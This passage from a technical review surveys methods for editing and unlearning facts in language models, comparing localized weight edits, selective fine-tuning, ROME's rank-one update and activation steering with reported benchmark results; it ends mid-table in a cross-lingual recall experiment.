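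To compare edits of equal size, Guo and colleagues also learned which individual weights to set to zero. Editing the fact lookup MLPs still did best on multiple choice, but they found no significant differences on paraphrases or similar facts. When they removed about 6 million weights chosen from the whole model, they removed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the fact lookup MLPs. This fits their view that training the whole model tends to change extraction. The evidence is weaker for edits guided by causal tracing, which removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% of those in the fact lookup MLPs.

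### Erasing facts from a known location

Such a comparison can fail if the researchers located the fact incorrectly. One solution is to decide in advance where the model will store it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* for *unlearning*, making a model forget some facts while keeping the rest.

In an initial unlearning test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, three existing localization methods scored lower than random selection. The test used questions about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors, and unlearning could change only those. The score was the area under a curve of the trade-off between forgetting and retention, where higher is better. Random selection scored 0.529 on Llama and 0.582 on OLMo, while the best localization method for each model scored 0.525 and 0.542. In two follow-up experiments,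 one localization method scored slightly higher than random selection on this measure but worse on another.

The main experiment removed the uncertainty about where the facts were:

1. Train the model on the facts it should keep.
2. Choose a random 10% of the neurons' output vectors and train only those on the facts it should later forget.
3. Unlearn the facts by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10%.

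If location matters, changing the vectors that learned the facts should work better than changing other vectors. Lee and colleagues compared the two choices under four unlearning methods, in both models and on two measures, and found no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons (all p > 0.3). Five repetitions per condition can't prove that the choices are equivalent, but the average differences were small and sometimes favoured the other vectors.

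Ordinary unlearning uses only the model's final answers, which might be too vague a signal for editing the right location to help. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained every MLP's output to match that of the model from step 1, which had never been trained on the facts. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

This is strong evidence against the idea that an edit has to change the exact weights that store a fact. It is weaker evidence about which layers to edit, because both selections were random samples from the whole network, and each included about 10% of the vectors in a typical layer. Changing one neuron could easily compensate for leaving another in the same MLP unchanged. Guo and colleagues, in contrast, compared modules at different depths.

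The trade-off curves also don't show whether the facts would return after further training. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA*. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights. Three of the groups were to be forgotten, so the researchers knew which 15% of the weights to target.

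They compared three published unlearning methods with one that could change only the target weights. To measure precision, they calculated the probability that a randomly chosen target weight would score higher than a randomly chosen other weight on measures of how unlearning had changed it. A value of 0.5 means the method doesn't distinguish target weights from others. For email addresses in the smaller model, the method restricted to target weights scored 0.915. SimNPO, the published method that forgot best, scored 0.515 but forgot almost as well as the restricted method.

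The two differed more when Boglioni and colleagues tried to bring the details back. They fine-tuned the models on other people's details, then asked each question up to 200 times and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people there were whose details the model revealed at least once. The model revealed the fewest people's email addresses after the method that targeted the right weights, but SimNPO did equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

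The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the method with the right weights also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A proper control would apply the same objective to a random 15% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues left this control out of their main comparison, which included a retraining test. Lee and colleagues had a similar control but didn't test retraining. An experiment with both would show whether targeting the right weights makes forgetting last longer. Boglioni and colleagues also caution that ordinary models may not store facts in such small sets of weights.

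### Where the studies really disagree

The conclusions sound contradictory mainly because the studies ask different questions:

| Study | How they chose where to edit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Causal tracing, for each fact | Other layers | Tracing barely predicts success |
| Guo and colleagues | Probes or path patching, for a whole set of facts | Output tracing, random modules, whole model | Often much better than output tracing, sometimes only slightly better than training everything |
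| Lee and colleagues | Known storage location | Random location | No significant difference |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Known storage location | Other unlearning methods | Fewer email addresses recovered, but no advantage over SimNPO for numbers |

Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and they favour editing similar layers. Hase and colleagues recommend always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer, and ROME's default in GPT-J is layer 6 of 28. The fact lookup layers in Gemma-7B, which also has 28 layers, were 2 to 7. Neither study shows that choosing a different layer for each fact works better than a good fixed choice.

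Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies measured success. ROME can insert an answer at almost any layer if the test uses the original prompt. Guo and colleagues found little difference in the original format, and localization's largest advantage appeared only on multiple-choice questions. Hase and colleagues tested paraphrases but not multiple choice, so their results can't rule out an advantage there. Localization could also help with specificity. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing methods based on causal tracing often changed similar but unrelated facts, and that selecting individual neurons preserved those facts better but somewhat reduced fluency.

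The disagreement is about whether an edit lasts only if it changes the place where a fact is stored. Guo and colleagues think so, because different prompts or further training can otherwise recover the original answer. Lee and colleagues found that editing other weights worked equally well, but they didn't test whether those edits survive further training.

### From overwriting right answers to correcting wrong ones

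Most of these experiments replace or erase a fact that the model recalls correctly, whereas correcting a retrieval error starts with a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues, for example, kept only CounterFact facts for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

When researchers overwrite a fact, any trace of the original answer is a problem because another prompt might extract it, but an edit that corrects a retrieval error needs a trace of the correct answer to work with. Suppose the model answers "Rome" when asked for the Colosseum's country, although a probe can find "Italy" in the subject's vector. A small change to extraction might then be enough to correct the answer. The evidence that extraction edits fail to erase facts doesn't show that they would fail to correct this kind of error.

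The problem of format is more likely to carry over. After an edit to extraction, the model may choose "Italy" after "is in the country of" but still choose "Rome" in a multiple-choice question. That might be acceptable if only one phrasing causes the error. If many do, strengthening "Italy" in the fact lookup MLPs could work better, even when those MLPs didn't cause the error, because every question about the Colosseum can use the stronger signal. But questions about its city would also receive that signal, much as ROME's change to Marco Reus's citizenship affected other answers about him.

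Enrichment failures match the experiments of Guo and colleagues more closely, because fixing an enrichment failure requires changing what the MLPs add to the subject's vector. But of the versions discussed here, only fact amplification and fact forcing strengthen a right answer, and neither used errors the model makes on ordinary prompts.

A direct test would sort a model's retrieval errors into enrichment and extraction failures. Researchers would then train the same number of weights in each of three places: the fact lookup MLPs, the modules whose patches repair the answer, and randomly chosen MLPs. They would compare all three with training the whole model. If locating the cause helps, the best modules to train should differ between the two kinds of error. If the same early-to-middle MLPs work best for both, researchers could train those by default without locating the cause of each error.

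## Fine-tuning only the selected weights

Selective fine-tuning follows the same steps whether a diagnosis or a fixed default picked the modules. Engineers choose a unit to train, freeze every other weight, and use a loss that rewards the corrected answers and penalizes damage elsewhere. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, one training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, M \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

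where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the mask $M$ is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest. The mask has to cover the whole update, because many optimizers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, even those with a zero gradient.

### Three losses

The loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

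$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}$ is the negative log-probability of the right answer on prompts the model got wrong. This term should include several versions of each prompt so that the model doesn't learn only one wording. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (Gangadhar and Stratos, 2024) creates versions with little effort by putting random text generated by the unedited model in front of each prompt. It also computes the loss only on the answer, so that the model isn't trained to reproduce the question.

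$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ covers facts that should stay as they are. With the first term alone, the model could learn to answer "Italy" for every landmark, or for every question about the Colosseum. The facts to keep should therefore include the countries of other landmarks and other facts about the Colosseum. The term can reward the right answers directly, or it can use a KL penalty against drift from the original model's predictions, similar to self-distillation. The KL version needs no labeled answers, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes, so it must not be applied to errors that still need correcting.

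$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on general text. It protects abilities that short factual prompts don't exercise, such as writing a paragraph without repeating the new answer.

Guo and colleagues used a loss of this kind and found the learning rate harder to get right than the weight on the edit term. When they edited 16 facts in Gemma-7B's fact lookup MLPs, the model learned at least 99.9% of the new answers at every learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0001. But accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep was 98.0% at the lowest rate and 69.8% at the highest, so testing only the edited facts would have missed the damage.

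### How much to train

The options differ enormously in size. These are approximate figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Unit | Trainable weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 218 million | 2.7% |
| One MLP | 176 million | 2.2% |
| One MLP's output matrix | 59 million | 0.7% |
| One attention head (its own query and output weights) | 1 million | 0.01% |
| One neuron | 12,288 | 0.0002% |

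Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained 160 parts of Llama-3-8B one at a time on 1,000 edits, covering five types of module in each of 32 layers. Almost all of the parts learned nearly every edit. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP generalized better to paraphrases, while training a single MLP matrix did less damage to general abilities. Training several layers or the full model worked so badly that Yang and colleagues dropped those options. RoseLoRA, an existing method that allows very few weights to change, learned only 1% of the edits, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training too few weights.

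One MLP's output matrix is therefore a sensible place to start. If the model can't learn the corrections in their original wording, the unit or the learning rate is too small. If it learns them but fails on paraphrases, adding more paraphrases to the edit term is a safer first remedy than enlarging the unit. If it starts to lose facts it should keep, lowering the learning rate is worth trying before shrinking the unit.

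### ROME's rank-one update

Among the common cases, ROME gives the edit the least freedom. In the key-value view of an MLP, the key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token. Multiplying it by the output matrix $W$ gives the value $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the residual stream at that token.

To correct the Colosseum's country, ROME first averages the key for "Colosseum" over several contexts to get $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Italy" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A KL penalty on a neutral prompt, "The Colosseum is a", discourages other changes to the subject. The new matrix follows from a formula:

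$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over many keys from ordinary text. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it is *rank-one*. It can change every entry of the matrix, but every row of the update is a multiple of the same row vector.

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. Of all the matrices with this property, $\hat{W}$ changes the outputs for ordinary keys the least, in the least-squares sense. $C$ therefore does part of the work that the keep and text losses do in gradient training. For any other key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

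$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the fraction for the Eiffel Tower is 0.03 (an invented value), the output for the Eiffel Tower moves by 3% of the full correction. For any question about the Colosseum, the fraction is about 1, because the formula does not prevent an edit to one fact from changing others about the same subject. This is why ROME's change to Marco Reus's citizenship spread to other facts about him.

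### Training a few neurons

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, trained only the neurons that contribute most to a fact. They found these neurons by applying causal tracing to single neurons, adding noise to the whole prompt instead of only the subject. Across 1,000 facts in two small GPT-2 models, about 1% of neurons contributed much more than the rest. The absolute effect was small in the example they plot, where restoring any one neuron added at most about 0.0003 to the probability.

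The targeted neurons were more specific to relations than to individual facts. In GPT-2 small, the most common targeted neuron for a relation appeared in 99% of that relation's facts on average. Relations with similar meanings, such as "is a native speaker of" and "The mother tongue of", also shared neurons. This is consistent with many of the neurons processing the relation, since adding noise to the whole prompt hides the relation as well as the subject. Changing these neurons to correct one landmark's country could therefore cause errors in other landmarks' countries.

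Zhou and colleagues deal with this through the training data. For each edit, they write prompts with the same relation and random subjects, and penalize any change in the model's predictions on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{edited}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}\right)$$

They call the method TNF-DA and tested it on 2,000 edits that replace a fact GPT-2 XL knows with a false one:

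| Method | New answer given | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.8% | 70.0% | 30.7% |
| TNF-DA | 98.5% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 90.2% | 76.4% | 96.0% |

TNF-DA did far better than the fine-tuning baseline, but it differed in both the weights it trained and the data it trained on, so the choice of neurons may have contributed little to the improvement. ROME did better than TNF-DA on all three measures.

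FiNE, the method in *Precise Localization of Memories*, selects neurons without adding noise. It scores neuron $i$ in a given layer by how much it directly adds to the logit of answer token $t$:

$$c_{i,t} = q_i\,(W_U W_{\text{out}})_{t,i}$$

where $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token, and the matrix product measures how far its output vector raises that token's logit. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons from all but the last few layers and learns a vector to add to each one's output weights. Its loss combines the edit term with a KL penalty on the prompt's own tokens and a penalty for repeating the new answer.

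In GPT-J, FiNE and ROME both inserted more than 99% of the new facts. FiNE preserved 84.2% of the answers to questions about other relations of the same subject, while ROME, whose formula permits damage to these answers, preserved only 37.4%. FiNE also did better when a question used another name for the subject (90.6%, against 74.1% for ROME).

The test is much less informative about the shared neurons that Zhou and colleagues found. In this dataset, only 0.9% of the prompts for checking side effects changed the subject, so damage to the same relation for other subjects would barely affect the results. FiNE also made the model's writing more repetitive. Its fluency score, which measures the variety of two- and three-word sequences, was 546, compared with 600 after ROME and 612 before editing. Adding a training loss on general text is an obvious remedy to try, because FiNE's KL penalty covers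 only the short factual prompt.

To correct a retrieval error, a method like FiNE would also need to choose carefully which answer to score. FiNE looks for the neurons that promote the model's current answer, which for the Colosseum would be "Rome". Changing those neurons may be right for a failure of extraction, but they probably aren't the ones that should have supplied "Italy".

### One fact in two stages

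A persistent wrong answer might be easier to replace if training first suppresses it. Ngugi (2025), in *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs*, tried this on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to change its answer about who developed the software library PyTorch from Meta AI to Google.

Ngugi ranked modules by activation size, two kinds of patching, and gradient size. He kept those in the top 10% on at least two measures, which gave ten matrices in three MLPs and two attention blocks. He trained them in two stages with (IA)³, which learns multipliers for a module's internal activations. These multipliers can then be merged into the weights. The first stage taught the model to say it wasn't sure who developed PyTorch. Ngugi merged that change, and the second stage taught the model to answer "Google".

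The model then answered "Google" 98.5% of the time, but it never gave the new answer after direct training with (IA)³. It also retained 72% of 100 unrelated facts, compared with about 40% after direct (IA)³ training and 20% after *LoRA*, which freezes each matrix and trains a small low-rank addition to it.

These figures give little support to localization. The test used the same 20 paraphrases as the training, repeated ten times each, and the experiment covered a single fact. Ngugi didn't compare the ten matrices with randomly chosen ones, so the two training stages alone could explain the whole improvement. The model also lost more than a quarter of unrelated facts to change one answer, which is a poor result, and neither stage included a loss term to preserve other facts.

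### Choosing the weights that matter least

In *LoKI*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) reversed the selection and trained the weights that contribute least to what the model already does. They used gradients to score each row of every MLP's output matrix by its effect on answers to MMLU questions. Each row controls one entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They then trained the lowest-scoring rows, the same number in every layer, and froze everything else.

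LoKI adapts a model to a new task rather than correcting facts. In one test, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to call software tools. With 30% of the rows trainable, LoKI scored 58.9% on the tool benchmark, about the same as LoRA's 58.3%. On six general benchmarks, scores fell by an average of 1.2% of their original value after LoKI and 16.1% after LoRA.

Little of that difference concerns stored facts. On TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to factual recall, scores fell by 1.1 points with LoRA and 0.3 with LoKI. LoRA's big losses were on two common-sense reasoning tests, where scores fell by 20 to 27 points.

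Spreading the changes evenly over the layers also seems to matter at least as much as sparing important weights. In a smaller model with 10% of the rows trainable, LoKI reduced general scores by 8.9%. Choosing the rows with the lowest importance scores without LoKI's equal quota for each layer reduced general scores by 30.5%, close to the 39.0% reduction from choosing the rows with the highest importance scores. Training random rows with an equal quota for each layer would show how much the importance scores contribute.

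LoKI's rule could still help with retrieval errors if researchers applied it inside a located module, training the rows of the chosen MLP that other facts use least. However, this would lose the even spread of trained weights across layers, which was the better-supported part of the method.

### Training on a model's own errors

The studies so far mostly overwrite correct answers or teach new skills. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to correcting errors, because it starts from problems that the same model sometimes solves and sometimes gets wrong. These are mathematics problems, where the failures are mostly in reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual recall.

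They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of 100 templates for school mathematics problems with 50 versions of each. The method has three steps:

1. Sample a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and find the *pivotal token*, where the solution turns. To find it, give the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one. The pivotal token is the first whose addition flips the final answer. In a problem about absent pupils, the model went wrong at "no", where "the" would have led to the right answer.
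2. Learn a mask over attention heads and neurons. A mask value $m_i$ of 1 doubles a module's output, and 0 leaves it alone. Training favours modules whose doubling raises the right token above the wrong one, with a penalty on the number selected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\left(\text{logit}_{\text{right}} - \text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\right) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

3. Remove the doubling and train only the selected modules for up to 50 steps, to widen the same gap between the two tokens.

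The mask selected between 0.17% and 1.59% of the modules. The table shows accuracy before training and the change in percentage points:

| Model | Before | Selected modules | All modules, same loss | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | +7.4 | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | +11.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | +4.4 | +4.2 | +5.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | +5.5 | +6.7 | +0.7 |

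Training only a tiny part of the network produced most of the improvement, but it had no clear advantage over training every module, which worked about as well in all four models. LoRA did best in two of them. However, LoRA was trained on full solutions instead of single tokens, so its column differs from the others in more than the choice of weights.

The mask didn't clearly reduce side effects either. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and two parts of MMLU, scores changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points, whether the selected modules or the full set were tuned. The mask did help Gemma 2 9B when Prakash and colleagues used a cruder method, which treats the first token where the two solutions differ as the pivotal one. Gemma's TriviaQA score then fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it. Restricting the update may therefore limit damage when the training signal is poor.

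Finding the right token helped more consistently than finding the right modules. When all modules were trainable, the more careful search for the pivotal token improved results by 2 to 3 points over the cruder one in every model. A careful search has less room to help with short factual answers, because the error usually appears in the first token. It could be more useful for thinking models that go wrong partway through recalling a list of facts.

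The training and test problems came from the same templates, with 26 versions of each template available for training and 20 for testing, so the improvement is in-domain. The mask finds modules that help when amplified, which may not be the modules that caused the error.

### Plain fine-tuning as a rival

Yang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning looked like a weak baseline in many editing papers because researchers implemented it badly. Researchers often train the model on one fact until it has learned it and then move on to the next, instead of going through the whole set repeatedly as in ordinary training. As a result, later facts overwrite earlier ones.

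Switching to the ordinary order made a big difference. For 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, Yang and colleagues raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method from 75.3% to 99.7%, and for Mistral-7B from 41.1% to 100%. Updating on several facts at once then reduced the damage to general abilities. They combined both changes with training a single module, and compared the result, LocFT-BF, with specialized editors on 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B:

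| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.3% |
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that tries to avoid disturbing stored facts | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the edits | 66.7% | 59.4% | 57.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

LocFT-BF also handled 100,000 edits to a 72-billion-parameter model, with 99.8% success on the edited questions and 57.6% on paraphrases. It did worse on CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 11.8% of its edits still worked with the added text, compared with 40.9% of MEMIT's.

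Part of LocFT-BF's advantage comes from training on each fact many times, whereas the methods it was compared with processed the edits in sequence. That isn't a problem when an engineer already has a list of errors to correct. If errors keep arriving, the engineer has to store the old corrections and include them in each new round of training.

LocFT-BF changes only one module, so its result also isn't evidence for untargeted training. Yang and colleagues chose the module by trying them all rather than by diagnosing the error, and in Llama-3-8B they settled on the output matrix in layer 22. That choice gave priority to general abilities. Paraphrase accuracy peaked in early layers, around 3 to 8, close to the fact lookup layers that Guo and colleagues found in the same model.

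*Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about edits that insert whole passages of text. Its best recipe trains only the output matrix of one layer's MLP, using every token of the answer. With this recipe, Llama-3-8B's answers to paraphrased questions had a word-overlap score of 65.5 with the intended text, compared with 43.3 for AnyEdit, the strongest specialized editor. Computing the loss on only the final token, as one common baseline does, ruined the result.

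Xiong and colleagues' work also exposes a weakness in the evidence for LocFT-BF. After each kind of edit, they measured the model's MMLU accuracy and compared its answers on unrelated or loosely related material with those of the unedited model. In one of their two datasets, no method changed MMLU accuracy by more than 1.2 points, yet the word overlap between the edited and unedited models' answers scored only 37 to 59 out of 100. Some of this difference is harmless rewording, but a broad benchmark can clearly miss changes to individual answers. Yang and colleagues' main comparison relies on broad benchmarks and doesn't test neighbouring facts, so LocFT-BF's specificity remains uncertain.

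*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, however, found that MEMIT generalized better than constrained fine-tuning in LLaDA. With settings that gave both methods a 60% success rate on the edited prompts, MEMIT's edits carried over to 36% of paraphrases and fine-tuning's to 21%. LLaDA generates text differently from the models above, so this doesn't overturn their results, but it suggests that fine-tuning's success depends on the model and the training recipe.

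The stronger baselines cast doubt on several earlier comparisons. Fine-tuning learned only 64% of the new facts in the FiNE experiments and none in Ngugi's, although Yang and colleagues could train almost any module to learn almost every edit. Some of the advantage credited to localization in such studies is probably due to poorly trained baselines. A fair test would compare the located module with a fixed early-to-middle MLP trained on the same data, with the same three losses and a separately tuned learning rate.

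## Editing activations instead of weights

A representation edit usually adjusts far fewer parameters than selective fine-tuning. Whoever runs the model can also weaken the edit or apply it only to certain questions.

### The basic operation

The most common edit adds a scaled vector to the output of an attention head:

$$z^{(l,i)} \leftarrow z^{(l,i)} + \alpha\, v^{(l,i)}$$

Here $z^{(l,i)}$ is the output of head $i$ in layer $l$, before the attention output matrix is applied. The added vector $v^{(l,i)}$ is often called a *steering vector*, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The same formula works for an MLP's output or the whole residual stream. A related edit multiplies an activation by a constant, which strengthens or weakens what the module already produces.

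Adding a fixed vector to a head's output doesn't change which tokens the head attends to or what it copies from them. If $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head, then

$$W_O(z + \alpha v) = W_O z + \alpha W_O v$$

so the residual stream receives the same extra vector, $\alpha W_O v$, whatever the prompt. The choice of head determines the layer where this vector enters and the directions it can take. In Llama 2-7B, for example, one head can write to only 128 of the 4,096 dimensions.

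Because the same vector is added for every prompt, it can correct many facts if it strengthens a step of recall, such as selecting countries, but not if it promotes a particular answer. Suppose that a model, when asked which country the Colosseum is in, gives "Rome" a score of 5 and "Italy" a score of 4. A vector that raises "Italy" by 2 corrects this answer but also makes "Italy" more likely as the country of the Eiffel Tower. A vector that raises every country by 2 also corrects the Colosseum answer, but it doesn't change the order of "France" and "Italy" for the Eiffel Tower.

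The vector's strength also matters. Suppose a question asks for the Colosseum's *city*, and the model gives "Rome" a score of 7 and "Italy" a score of 4. Raising every country's score by 2 keeps "Rome" ahead, but raising them by 4 makes the model answer "Italy". Adding the vector only to questions about countries would avoid this, but requires some way to recognize those questions.

A rank-one weight edit has a selection mechanism of this kind built in, as *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) points out. Adding $b a^\top$ to a layer's attention output matrix $W$ changes its output by

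$$(W + b a^\top)\,o - W o = \langle a, o \rangle\, b$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the layer's heads. The edit adds the vector $b$ with a strength that depends on how well $o$ matches $a$. ROME's update works the same way at an MLP.

### Vectors computed from examples

One way to obtain a vector is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts or answers and subtract the average activations:

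$$v = \bar{z}_{+} - \bar{z}_{-}$$

*Inference-time intervention* (ITI) edits activations to make a model's answers more truthful. It trains a linear probe on each attention head's output to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and adds the truthful-minus-untruthful difference in activations to their outputs. *Representation engineering* (RepE) computes the difference in activations between contrasting prompts and adds it to whole layers instead of single heads.

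These methods need few examples and don't train the vectors by gradient descent. But the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets on average. If the truthful answers are also more cautious, the vector will make the model more cautious. Another weakness is that ITI chooses heads using probes, which can find information that the model doesn't use.

### Learning the vectors

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, trained the vectors instead. Their method, LoFiT, has two steps, both with the model's own weights frozen:

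1. Multiply every head's output, entry by entry, by $1 + A$, and train the scaling factors $A$ on the task. A penalty keeps most of them small. Select the heads with the largest $\lVert A \rVert$.
2. Discard the scaling factors and train an offset vector $v$ for each selected head. The finished model adds these offsets at every token.

The experiments used at most 500 training examples per task, and the first comparison selected 3% of the heads. Of the three tasks, only TruthfulQA depends mainly on what the model already knows. In MQuAKE, the prompt states an altered fact and the model has to answer a question that follows from it. CLUTRR tests reasoning about family relationships.

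The TruthfulQA results make it possible to separate the benefit of training the vectors from the benefit of choosing the heads. These are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly:

| Edit | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| ITI | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| RepE | 38.5 | 46.8 | 43.7 |
| Trained offsets on random heads | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
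| Trained offsets on ITI's heads | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| LoFiT | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

Training the offsets mattered much more than how the heads were chosen. With ITI's heads, trained offsets scored 24 to 27 points higher than ITI's computed vectors. Switching to LoFiT's heads added at most another 4 points. Localization still helped, because LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 2 to 12 points. On CLUTRR, though, random heads worked about as well as selected ones.

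Some of the improvement may come from less informative answers. When Llama 2-7B generated its own answers to TruthfulQA, LoFiT raised the share that GPT-4 judged truthful from 35.7% to 67.2%. But the share judged informative fell from 92.7% to 87.5% with LoFiT, and to 81.4% with ITI.

Yin and colleagues also compared LoFiT with LoRA, this time selecting 10% of the heads. Average scores on the three tasks were similar: 75.9% for LoFiT and 77.1% for LoRA in Gemma-7B, 74.1% and 72.6% in Llama 2-7B, and 75.6% and 75.1% in Llama 2-13B. LoFiT trained only 12,000 to 20,000 numbers for its final offsets, compared with 3 to 7 million for LoRA. With 100 examples or fewer, LoFiT did better than LoRA on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, so it could be useful to an engineer with only a short list of errors.

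LoRA scored 1.3 points higher than LoFiT on average in both Llama models on four tests of common sense, question answering and mathematics. Yin and colleagues think training more parameters helps on these tasks because they require the model to draw out knowledge from pretraining. If they are right, LoFiT may be less suited to retrieval errors than its TruthfulQA results suggest.

### What LoFiT does outside its training data

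For an out-of-domain test, Yin and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA and tested it on other datasets. They turned TriviaQA and Natural Questions into multiple-choice tests. The table includes RED, which trains offsets and scaling factors throughout the network without choosing modules:

| Edit | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
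| None | 33.7% | 76.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| ITI | 40.0% | 72.7% | 60.6% | 37.3% |
| RED | 54.0% | 74.9% | 63.3% | 35.4% |
| LoRA | 51.3% | 73.5% | 62.0% | 41.0% |
| LoFiT | 54.5% | 76.7% | 64.4% | 40.5% |

LoFiT improved TruthfulQA the most and was the only edit that didn't lower any of the other scores. This is good evidence that it did little harm, but only weak evidence that it corrects errors out of domain, where the largest improvement was 1.5 points. The test also had no version with random heads, so the small number of trained parameters could explain the result just as well as the choice of heads could.

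*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a later method, JoLA, which combines LoFiT's two steps. The paper criticizes LoFiT because users have to set the number of heads by hand and the selection can't change while the offsets are training. LoFiT also selects heads by scaling their outputs but edits them by adding vectors, and the best heads to scale may not be the best to add to. JoLA gives each head two gates with values between 0 and 1, and training encourages the gates to close completely on heads that don't need an edit.

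The mismatch between selecting heads by scaling and editing them by adding offsets may not matter much. Yin and colleagues removed it by selecting the heads with the largest trained offsets, but average accuracy was lower, at 69.9% compared with 73.4% when they selected heads by scaling.

### Translating an answer the model has already found

Unlike the studies above, *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) began by identifying a failed step of recall. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, covering ten relations such as currencies and official languages. In the five non-English languages, the model answered only 21.3% of prompts correctly.

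Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token. In successful runs, the English answer typically rose to first place around layer 21 of 28, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21, and they describe these as translation failures. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not rank first at that layer.

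The 21.7% share for translation failures depends on the layer. The same calculation with figures from the paper's appendix gives 12% at layer 20, 22% to 25% at layers 21 to 25, and 51% at layer 26. The matching rule also accepts any token that appears inside the right answer, so a fragment could count as a match. Translation failures are clearly a substantial group, but their exact share is uncertain.

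The model could often translate the same answers when asked directly. With prompts such as "Please translate this word into Spanish", it got 56.1% right. To bring this ability into factual recall, Lu and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over translation prompts ($T$) and over recall prompts ($C$), and took the difference at each layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \bar{h}_{T}^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_{C}^{(\ell)}$$

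They then added $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ to the last token's vector on new recall prompts. Layer 21 worked best on a validation set. The share of correct English answers that the model converted into correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, averaged over the five languages. Building $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ requires the answers to the training facts, but it can then be applied to a new question without knowing the answer.

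For errors where the English answer was missing, they made a second vector. They averaged the activations on recall prompts that came after five solved examples, and added this average at layer 3 with a strength of 2. Both vectors are the same for all languages and relations. Here is the accuracy on test questions:

| Language | No edit | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
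| Chinese | 2.4% | 24.7% | 36.3% | 41.8% |
| Japanese | 6.5% | 19.5% | 31.5% | 33.9% |
| Korean | 10.5% | 24.2% | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Spanish | 36.2% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| English | 61.3% | 58.9% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

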